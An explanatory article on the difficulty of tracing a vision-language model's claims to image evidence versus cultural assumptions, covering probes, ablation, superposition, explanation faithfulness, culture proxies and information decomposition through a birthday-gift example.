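# Why it is hard to trace a multimodal model's claim to the observation or cultural assumption behind it

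## What would it take to trace a claim to its evidence and its assumptions?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text and outputs text; people use such models to answer questions about photographs, caption charts and read documents. The output depends partly on the input and partly on stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Stored knowledge includes a good deal about how people usually behave, which differs between countries, religions and families. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check the model's answers, may therefore want to know which part of an answer came from the picture and which part came from an expectation about people, but can rarely tell from the wording.

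Suppose a photograph of a birthday party shows a wrapped present on a table. A user asks how the party went, and the model outputs, "The host did not like the gift."

That sentence is a claim, one checkable statement in a model's answer. The photograph shows an unopened present but no sign of dislike. The unopened present is an observation, a specific part of the input that could support the claim. Getting from the observation to the claim requires a further belief, roughly that hosts open gifts at once unless they don't want them. This is a cultural assumption, an unstated belief about what is normal in some group, and it is wrong for many hosts. Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture*, an online profile of the country's etiquette, notes that Indonesians do not open gifts immediately on receiving them. At a party in Jakarta, leaving the present wrapped would be ordinary good manners and no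 evidence of the host's feelings. The user named no country, so the model used its cultural default, the assumption it applies when the input names no culture.

An auditor tracing a claim asks what the model took from the input, what it assumed, and whether the claim would change if either of those changed.

Looking at the photograph only partly answers the first question. It shows the present, but the claim could also have come from a guest's expression, or from no part of the image, since training text surely contains many stories about disappointing presents. Nothing in the photograph helps answer the second question. The third is the one experiments can address, because someone can swap in an opened present, or add the words "This party is in Indonesia", and run the model again.

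### How the model gets from pixels to a sentence

The common design joins a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, that takes images 336 pixels on a side and cuts them into patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and mixes in information from other patches. The list for the patch with the ribbon may therefore already contain information about the table and the people near it.

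The projector, often a small network, converts these lists into visual tokens, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. The user's question becomes text tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same format, and the model then processes both kinds of token as a single sequence.

The language model is a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each position t in the sequence it keeps a running vector h, a list of some thousands of numbers, and each layer l adds two updates to it:

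h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + feed-forward(l, t)

Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of the question can receive information about the wrapped box from a visual token and about "party" from a text token. The feed-forward step processes each position separately. Both steps use weights learned in training, so stored knowledge can enter at either step.

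Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) write out the feed-forward step for the models they studied in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. Leaving aside constant terms, the layer multiplies its input vector by two weight matrices to get u and v. It then computes g by applying a smooth function, SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), to each entry of u, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It multiplies g and v entry by entry, and a third matrix brings the product back to the width of the running vector. A neuron is one entry of g, and its activation is its value for a given token. More loosely, "activations" means all the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output.

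After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(claim | image, question) = Σ log p(token i | image, question, earlier tokens)

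This log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the sentence is more likely. It is a more sensitive measure than the text, because an edit to the photograph can make the model's wording much less likely without changing the wording itself.

The model never has to produce the phrases "present, unopened" or "hosts open gifts at once". If it encodes them, it does so as patterns in the same running vectors. These patterns can overlap because a vector can encode more features than it has entries, which researchers call superposition.

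### Probes and ablation

Two basic tools work on activations directly. The first, a probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property from them. To test whether a model encodes that a present is wrapped, a researcher collects photographs of wrapped and opened presents, records the activation vector h at some layer and position for each, and trains a classifier on these vectors, often one as simple as score = w·h + b. If the classifier does well on new photographs, the activations encode the property, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also predict the photograph's brightness, even if brightness had no effect on the model's claim about what the host thought of the gift.

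Probing for the assumption is harder than probing for the observation because the classifier needs labelled examples. Researchers can label photographs by looking at whether the gift is open. But they don't know for which prompts the model assumed that hosts open gifts at once, so they have to label prompts by a proxy, such as the country in the prompt or the model's answer.

Ablation means switching off part of a model or its input to see how the output changes. Zhao and colleagues set entries of g to zero at every token while the model answers questions about images from a particular culture. They switch off 1% of the neurons at a time, choosing those that fire more on one culture's questions than on others'. They compare the loss of accuracy with that from switching off a random 1%, and also measure it on the other cultures' questions. Both controls are needed because zeroing thousands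 of neurons can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which would lower accuracy somewhat whatever the neurons did. Accuracy fell disproportionately on the matching culture's questions, which is better evidence that the model uses those neurons than a probe can give. However, the method covers only the language model and would miss any cultural sorting that happens earlier, in the vision encoder.

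Applying the same idea to the input puts the auditor's third question in numerical form. Suppose the log-probability of "The host did not like the gift" takes the following invented values.

| | No country named | "This party is in Indonesia" |
|---|---|---|
| Present wrapped | −6 | −9 |
| Present opened | −11 | −11 |

The wrapped present doesn't contribute a fixed amount to the claim, which loses 5 points in the left column when the present is opened but only 2 in the right. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for inspecting multimodal models, uses a standard definition of this kind of interaction. A function f has an interaction between an image part x₁ and a text part x₂ if and only if f(x₁, x₂) cannot be written as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) for any functions g₁ and g₂. If the effects of the picture and text simply added up, opening the present would take off the same number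 of points in both columns. They could hardly just add up here, because the assumption makes a wrapped box evidence about the host.

Even a table this clean would only partly answer the second question. The drop from −6 to −9 is equally consistent with a model that replaced "hosts open gifts at once" with the Indonesian custom and with one that outputs fewer unflattering claims whenever the prompt names a country.

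### The record that an end-to-end model lacks

In a contrasting example, also constructed, the system works in separate stages. A detector outputs "wrapped box on table, ribbon intact". A second component selects a norm from a list and outputs "hosts open gifts on receipt; a closed gift means dislike". A third takes both lines as input and outputs the conclusion. The auditor can see that the second line is wrong for Jakarta, replace it with the custom that the Cultural Atlas describes, and rerun the last stage.

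An end-to-end model, which developers train as a single system from input to answer, doesn't have to produce an intermediate record that a person can read, and it lacks all of these lines. The auditor can still rebuild something like the detector's line by looking at the photograph, but can't recover the norm in a similar way because it exists only in the weights.

A written record is not a guarantee either, because the detector is probably a neural network with its own opaque steps, and somebody has to check that the last stage really used the norm it was given. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on them. Testing is needed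 to show how far real systems that record their evidence avoid this problem.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A user can ask the end-to-end model for its reasons, and it will output something like "The present is still wrapped, which suggests that the host was not interested in it." The model generates this explanation by the same token-by-token process as the answer. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match what produced the claim, even though it looks like the pipeline's record.

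Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

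Cultural assumptions make the confusion worse. A reader who shares the model's default will find the explanation about the wrapped present sensible, while a reader in Jakarta may find it absurd. Neither reaction shows whether the explanation is faithful, and one that sounds absurd may well be. A panel of raters would tend to reward explanations that fit their own customs.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests then used in place of human judgement rested on three assumptions: that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The invented table above violates the third assumption. Because a determined critic can nearly always find a counter-example to a method, Jacovi and Goldberg propose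 treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the region of inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxy tests whose conclusions vary across tasks and models.

One such proxy is to edit the evidence that an explanation cites and ask the model again. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) do this for images in *EDCT-Bench*. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights need not change the answer, because the other cues suffice, but the new explanation must stop citing headlights. On their 300 image-question pairs, the best of six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, scored 0.60, where 1 would mean that every answer and explanation fitted the edited image. A failure is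 evidence of a gap between the explanation and the model's internal process, but a pass shows only that these edits exposed no inconsistency, and Ding and colleagues do not offer it as proof that the two match.

A model can also know a norm but fail to apply it. It might answer "no" when a user asks whether Indonesian hosts open gifts straight away, and still output that the host in the photograph disliked the present. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which includes a text-only test item on this gift custom, reports that Gemma-3-12B, given only the country, chose the documented behaviour in 83.7% of two-option questions across 75 countries but produced it in 63.2% of free answers. So even if a model answers a question about the custom correctly, or a probe for the custom succeeds, the model may still have ignored it when interpreting the photograph.

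### What "culture" means in this research

To test any of this, researchers need to say which culture a question belongs to, and they nearly always use a proxy. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) survey over 375 papers in *CultureMINE* and find that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), language is the dominant proxy in multilingual work because every prompt is in some language, while richer context is often missing. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) says cultural groups are most commonly defined by country borders. The two claims can overlap, since a dataset can sort its questions by language and still treat the speakers as a nation. For images, the usual unit combines country and language. Romero and colleagues, for example, sort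 their 10,374 questions into 39 country-language pairs, such as Indonesia-Indonesian and Indonesia-Javanese.

The pairs are better than either label alone. The label "Spanish" would cover a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires, an example from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. But Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss differences between cities and between age groups, and that local common knowledge is only a proxy for culture. Many of their questions ask for the name of a dish or a landmark, and a model can answer those correctly but still apply the wrong custom to a gift.

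Labels also get coarser as researchers reuse them. Zhao and colleagues form an "Indonesia" group by pooling the Indonesian, Javanese, Minangkabau and Sundanese questions. By contrast, the Cultural Atlas page follows its rule about unopened gifts with separate advice for three groups: Chinese Indonesians may decline a present two or three times before accepting it, gifts for Muslim Indonesians should contain no pork or alcohol, and leather is unsuitable for Hindu Indonesians. Some divisions hardly appear in the research. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) gives caste as an example and traces the choice of demographic categories to Western debates about diversity.

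Averages over a country can hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two equal-sized groups whose members choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the national average of 0.5. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating proxies such as country as partial evidence about culture. Adding "Indonesia" to the prompt for the party photograph therefore measures how the model responds to the country's name, and the family in the picture may follow a different custom from the one the model associates with that name.

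## How does training mix what the model sees with what it already knows?

The model's claim about the party photograph would be easier to trace if the model encoded the observation "the present is still wrapped" and the assumption "hosts open gifts at once" in separate sets of numbers. Training doesn't require this separation. Developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and an encoding that mixes the two can do this as well as one that separates them, sometimes using less of the model's capacity.

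Researchers call this mixing entanglement, but they use the word for at least three things. The first is superposition, in which features share dimensions. The second is that features that often appear together in the training data may get similar encodings, or a single one. The third is that words in the prompt may change the activations that encode the image as they pass through the model's layers. Better tools for reading activations could help with superposition, but separating two features that training has merged may take new training data. Detecting the prompt's effect requires running the same image with different prompts.

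### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied shared dimensions in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

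h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, with errors on important features counting for more. Before the bias and the ReLU, the rebuilt value of feature i is

|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all other features j.

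The |Wᵢ|²xᵢ term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference vanishes if the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions allow only m perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more than m features, because the interference outweighs the benefit.

With a ReLU, however, sharing dimensions helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero for most inputs. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference on the absent features to zero, and a small negative bias removes small positive interference too. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of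 the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, the five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The names below stand for things a model might encode about a party. The reading of one feature from another is the cosine of the angle between their directions.

| Feature | Direction | Reading if only the wrapped present is there | Reading if the wrapped present and lit candles are there |
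|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped present | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Unhappy host | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Lit candles | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Balloons | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Paper hats | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only the present is in the picture, the reading for the unhappy host is 0.31, although nobody looks unhappy. A bias of −0.31 brings this reading down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings. The bias also lowers the reading for the present to 0.69, which the network can correct by making all its directions about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to about −0.45.

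The scheme fails when the candles are lit as well. The directions for the present and the candles add up to a vector that points exactly along "unhappy host", at 0.62 of its length. After the bias and the ReLU, the unhappy host is the only feature with a reading above zero, even though it is absent. Nobody could tell from this vector alone whether there was a present with candles or a mildly unhappy host.

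Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Typical interference can also be much smaller than 0.31 in a real model, whose vectors have thousands of entries, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

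*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how many features can be active at once before the readings become unreliable. It uses the same formula, simplified so that each feature is either on or off, and counts a reading as correct if the rebuilt list is above zero for exactly the features that are on. If n features switch on independently and their directions in d dimensions are close to evenly spread, the reading is correct with high probability for up to the order of d/log n active features. A guarantee for every possible combination covers far fewer active features, on the order of √d even for the most evenly spread directions. For a million features in a vector of 4,096 numbers, these expressions come to about 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors. The lower limit seems the safer guide for a party scene, because cakes,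 candles and presents don't appear independently.

It is less certain that large models work this way. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this could happen without a shortage of dimensions. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents two features with the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere with each other. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can come to respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each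 feature to have its own. They add that the tools that break activations into interpretable features can succeed where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't show that a model uses it.

### Features that come together in the data

The calculation above treated features as independent, which cultural features are not. Clothes, food, furniture and manners come in bundles.

Elhage and colleagues also trained their toy network on features that always appeared together. Given enough dimensions, the network stored them in perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions it put them side by side, and with fewer still it merged them. For two features a and b, the merged network keeps only the combination (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference (a − b)/√2. If a is a batik shirt, made from a patterned cloth associated with Indonesia, and b is a present that stays wrapped during the party,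 a photograph with only the shirt gives a reading of 0.5 for each. A photograph with only the wrapped present gives the same vector, so no probe on that vector could tell the two photographs apart, although the difference might survive at another layer or position.

The toy network merges features only as a last option, but a milder kind of mixing may be common. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with real word statistics. The team cut Wikipedia text into chunks, recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each chunk, and trained a similar network to compress and rebuild these lists. Interference between words that often occur together turned out to be useful. "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right, and if all twelve months appear in a chunk, their effects on "Christmas"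 cancel out.

Prieto and colleagues show that, in the ideal case where the m dimensions capture all the correlations in the data, the interference on feature i equals (1 − |Wᵢ|²) times the feature's own value. If |Wᵢ|² is 0.3, the word itself supplies 30% of its reading, and the words that usually appear with it supply the other 70%. A strong reading for "Christmas" can therefore come largely from other words, which makes it harder to trace the evidence behind it.

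This arrangement also needs smaller weights, which matters because developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the idealised analysis, storing d features separately in m dimensions and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that sum to about d, while relying on correlations requires only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenfold reduction. In the experiments, words clustered by meaning when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. So correlated features may end up close together even in a model with enough room to separate them, which one would not expect from the original toy results.

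Prieto and colleagues note in passing that the interference fits less well when an input's correlations differ from those in the training data. They trained small networks on word lists, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a vision-language model. But the same kind of error is plausible in the party example. If stories in the training text often pair unopened presents with disappointed hosts, the wrapped box could raise the reading for disappointment in any photograph. This interference would help where the pairing holds, but it would cause a mistake in Jakarta, where it doesn't.

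More data of the same kind may not solve this problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) considers data that arise from several independent factors, such as an object's shape and position. It calls a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes one entry of the representation. The paper proves that for any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets mix all the original ones yet produce exactly the same distribution of data. A learner that sees only the data therefore can't tell which set is the real one, even with unlimited data, and a representation that separates one set must mix another. Identifying the real set requires either labels or assumptions that the designers build into the model and that happen to suit the data.

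Two factors z₁ and z₂ that follow independent standard bell curves make this concrete. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u₁ and u₂ also follow independent standard bell curves. A plot of many (u₁, u₂) points looks the same as a plot of many (z₁, z₂) points, because it is the same round cloud turned by 45 degrees. We therefore can't tell from the cloud that z₁ and z₂, rather than u₁ and u₂, are the true factors.

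Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew, using six methods designed to separate those factors without labels. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers could not identify those runs without the labels.

The theorem has limits that matter for cultural cues. It covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data have structure that may lead some models to the right factors. It also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Finally, it applies to learning without labels, and vision-language models get a kind of label from the text attached to their training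 images.

Suppose that in the training photographs, every party with an unopened present includes a batik shirt, and vice versa. One model could learn to associate the captions with the shirt, another with the unopened present, and a third with a single feature that combines them. All three would fit the data equally well, and more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish them. A few photographs of batik shirts beside opened presents could distinguish them, as could captions that explained the custom of leaving presents unopened. Such captions are probably scarce, because people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Real correlations are weaker than this, so the data usually contain some exceptions, but if the exceptions are rare, getting them wrong adds little to a model's training loss.

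### Text that changes the image tokens

Training can start mixing images and text in the vision encoder. Many encoders come from CLIP-style training, which matches images with their captions, so the features an image activates already reflect what captions tend to mention. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, to sort CLIP's features by whether images or texts activated them more. Most fell in a middle group that responded to both, but this is weak evidence of mixing. The group included everything within one standard deviation of the average, which would be about two thirds of the features in any roughly bell-shaped distribution.

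In their removal test on photographs of people, removing the features that images activated most lowered the score for the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785. Removing the text-dominated features lowered it to 0.828, and removing a random set lowered it to 0.815. The image-dominated features mattered most, but nearly all of the information about gender remained without them. Sorting features by modality therefore does not cleanly separate the visual evidence.

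Further mixing happens inside the language model. Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so a question can alter the visual tokens only if it comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first when they tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. Their images showed a few coloured shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle. The prompts asked how many shapes had some property, whether a shape with that property was present, or which shape was on a given side of another.

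For each layer, Song and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the visual tokens of a single object, whether the question was about that object. In Qwen, accuracy started near 50%, which is chance, and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in every layer when the prompt was empty, listed the objects in the image, or listed objects not in the image. So the information the probe detected came from the question, and mentioning an object was not enough to produce it.

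To see whether the model used this information, they took the activations of objects when the question was about them, subtracted the activations of the same objects when it was not, and averaged the differences. They then added the resulting vector to other objects. In a picture with one green shape, adding it to a blue cross changed the answer to "How many green shapes are there?" from 1 to 2. On questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly, these edits produced the intended wrong answer about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same size did so less often. Vectors from the synthetic images also worked on 100 ordinary photographs, after some tuning of their strength and of the layers they were added to.

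The prompt also changed how strongly the tokens encoded what was in the image. Telling the model to focus on shape strengthened the encoding of each object's shape, and telling it to focus on colour did the same for colour. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the layers, the model became less confident in the correct answer, even if the freeze began in the last few layers. The rewriting therefore helped the model answer, so an auditor can't treat all influence of text on image tokens as contamination. However, the encoding of what the model saw changes with the question.

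These experiments dealt with shapes and colours, and it is an open question whether the name of a country has a similar effect. One way to find out is to vary the order of the prompt. If "This party is in Indonesia" comes after the photograph, it can't change the visual tokens for the gift, so any effect on the claim must arise at later positions. If it comes first, it may change those tokens.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, describe a more harmful influence, one that does not depend on the question. They argue that developers, in fitting visual tokens to the language model's format, pull them too far towards the directions typical of text. To measure this they collected the vectors for words in captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. For each visual token v at a given layer they then calculated

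alignment = |projection of (v − m) onto the text directions| / |v − m|,

where m is the average text vector. A value of 1 would mean that the token differs from the average text vector only along text directions. The score was high in the early and middle layers and fell sharply once they left out the top few components.

A high score alone doesn't show that beliefs about the world have entered the visual tokens, since a few directions could dominate both kinds of vector for purely technical reasons. Saini and colleagues therefore removed the top components from the visual tokens and looked at the effect on hallucinations in captions, which are mentions of things that are not in the image.

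| Before and after removal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that mention an absent object | 35.2% → 29.8% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| Mentioned objects that are absent | 10.4% → 8.2% | 15.8% → 13.0% |
| Objects in the image that the captions mention | 67.1% → 67.5% | 77.9% → 75.1% |

Hallucinations became less common in both models. LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, so part of its improvement may come from more cautious captions. Most hallucinations remained in both models, which suggests that expectations also come from other sources, such as the language model's weights.

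It is unclear what the removed directions encode. When Saini and colleagues converted the vectors for single image patches into the nearest words, they mostly got "a", "by" and punctuation marks before the removal, and words like "doorway" and "refrigerator" after it. That looks more like grammar than beliefs about the world. But they also tested photographs of dining tables with no people, cups or bottles, where the unmodified model often mentioned these anyway. Removing the directions cut such errors by more than half on average. This is their closest result to the wrapped present, because the model fills a gap in the picture with what usually goes there. A cultural default might work similarly, but it concerns what people do and feel, and it need not lie in the same few directions as cups and bottles.

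### Mixed encodings can still be readable

A mixed encoding can often be decoded perfectly. In the bell-curve example, anyone with labelled cases can recover the first factor exactly, because (u₁ + u₂)/√2 = z₁ and an ordinary linear probe can learn that sum. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues limits what a learner can find in unlabelled data, not what an auditor can find with good labels. For cultural assumptions, though, good labels are hard to get.

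Knowing how many features can be active also helps. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, red, green and blue are stored as three evenly spaced directions in two dimensions. A dark red then has the same vector as a salmon pink that contains all three colours. Someone who knows that at most two of the colours are present can tell that the vector represents the dark red.

The probes of Saini and colleagues support the same view. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, and removing the top text components improved the classifiers' performance at every layer. Deleting part of a vector can't add information, so the details must already have been there in a form that a simple classifier had trouble picking up.

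Changing a single feature is harder than reading it. In the pentagon, an auditor could test whether the wrapped present affects the claim about the host by subtracting the present's direction and rerunning the model. But this would also lower the reading for the unhappy host by 0.31 and raise the reading for lit candles by 0.81. If the claim then became less likely, the auditor would not know which of these changes was responsible.

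Tracing a claim to its source is impossible only in extreme cases, when training has merged two features or two different scenes produce an identical vector. In other cases, the difficulty depends on how many features are active together, how closely they are correlated and how far the photograph departs from the training data. For example, a probe for unhappy hosts could work on nearly every party in a test set but fail on the one in Jakarta, because a wrapped present is usually a useful cue but is misleading there.

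## Does every claim have one observation that supports it?

Suppose a model had no mixed encodings at all. One entry in its vectors holds w, which is 1 if the present is wrapped and 0 if it is open. Another holds n, which is 1 if custom requires hosts to open gifts at once and 0 if it requires them to wait. Neither entry encodes anything else. The model then computes

support for "The host did not like the gift" = w × n.

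An auditor could read both entries correctly and still be unable to say how much of the support came from the photograph. When w and n are both 1, the support is 1, and setting either to 0 reduces it to 0, so the full amount depends on the present and also on the norm. Cleaner features would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from multiplying w and n.

Other claims have more support than they need. If the user's prompt mentions a seventh birthday and the cake in the photograph has seven candles, either is enough to support the claim that the child is turning seven, so the claim has no single piece of evidence behind it.

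### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, puts numbers on these structures. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, adapted it to multimodal data. Let X₁ be the image, X₂ the text and Y the answer. The mutual information I(X₁; Y) is the number of bits by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, averaged over many examples. The information that image and text provide together has four parts:

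I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Redundancy, R, is information that both inputs contain, such as the child's age in the example above. Uniqueness, U₁ or U₂, is information that only one input contains, such as the colour of the balloons when the text doesn't mention it. Synergy, S, is information that appears only when someone combines the inputs. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of sarcasm, where the words and the speaker's expression conflict. "What a lovely present" is praise on its own, and a scowl alone could have many causes, but together they suggest that the speaker means the opposite.

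The image alone provides R + U₁, and the text alone provides R + U₂. That makes three measurable totals for four unknowns, and they determine only a difference:

R − S = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y)

Equal amounts of redundancy and synergy therefore cancel out. To separate them, Liang and colleagues use an existing definition based on the least information that image and text together could provide about the answers if the images and texts were re-paired without changing how each relates to the answers on its own. Synergy is the information the real pairing provides beyond this minimum.

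Suppose that w and n are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the question is whether the host followed the custom. The answer is yes if the present is open where hosts should open it, or wrapped where they should wait. Neither w nor n alone provides any information about the answer, but together they determine it, so the synergy S is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. The product w × n has less synergy, 0.5 bits, and has 0.31 bits of redundancy because either an open present or a custom of waiting is enough to make the support zero.

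Liang and colleagues estimate that synergy makes up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, which uses artificial scenes. People who rated 50 examples from each dataset also gave synergy the highest rating. Some of this synergy comes from the format, because nobody can answer a question without seeing it, and VQA 2.0 deliberately pairs the same question with different images. The figures don't show that the evidence within a photograph is spread over several places.

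To measure models instead of datasets, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 26 open models on four multiple-choice datasets. They ran each model with both inputs, then with the image or the text replaced by random noise of a similar scale. Redundancy and image-only information were small in all cases, so nearly all the variation was in synergy and text-only information. The text-only share was higher on a set of medical questions and on one of the two hallucination tests. Xiu and colleagues interpret this share as language-side knowledge. But when the image is replaced, the model still has both the question's wording and whatever its weights add to it, so the text-only measure would not separate a cultural default from the wording.

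The amounts also depend on how the researcher divides the input. Liang and colleagues described the same artificial data points first by two coordinates and then by an angle and a distance. The total information was the same, but the redundancy was zero when they used angle and distance. So whether a claim rests on one observation or two can depend on whether the auditor counts the box and its ribbon as one thing.

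### Equal shares from opposite structures

These quantities are averages over many examples, whereas an auditor usually has a single claim. For a single claim one can measure D, the fall in its log-probability when someone removes an input:

D_image = log P(claim | image, text) − log P(claim | text)

D_text and D_both are the falls from removing the text and from removing both. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, splits D_both between the two inputs. Removing the image first costs D_image. Removing it after the text costs D_both − D_text. The rule takes the average of the two:

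image share = ½(D_image + D_both − D_text)

text share = ½(D_text + D_both − D_image)

The shares always add up to D_both. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to put image and text scores on a common scale.

In the following invented cases, removing both inputs lowers the log-probability by 4, which makes the claim about 55 times less likely.

| | D_image | D_text | D_both | Image share | Text share |
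|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Synergistic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate contributions | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The redundant case could be the claim that the child is turning seven. The prompt and the candles in the photograph both give the age, so the claim loses nothing if either the prompt or the photograph is removed, and 4 points if both are. The image share is ½(0 + 4 − 0) = 2. For the synergistic case, suppose the user asks what the guest on the left is holding, and the model outputs "a balloon". The claim loses all 4 points if either the photograph or the question is removed, and nothing more if the other is then removed too. The image share is ½(4 + 4 − 4) = 2.

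An auditor who receives only the shares can't tell whether either input alone was enough, whether the model needed both, or whether each contributed separately. The three D values distinguish these cases, because D_image + D_text − D_both is −4 in the redundant case, 4 in the synergistic case and 0 when the contributions are separate. *SHAPE* (2022) defines a score for cooperation between two modalities (kinds of input) that reduces to the same expression.

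The ambiguity is built into the Shapley formula. If we apply it to bits of information instead of log-probabilities, the image's share is U₁ + ½R + ½S, so redundancy (R) and synergy (S) have the same weight. Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, reach the same result for a different problem, dividing inequality among attributes such as region and industry.

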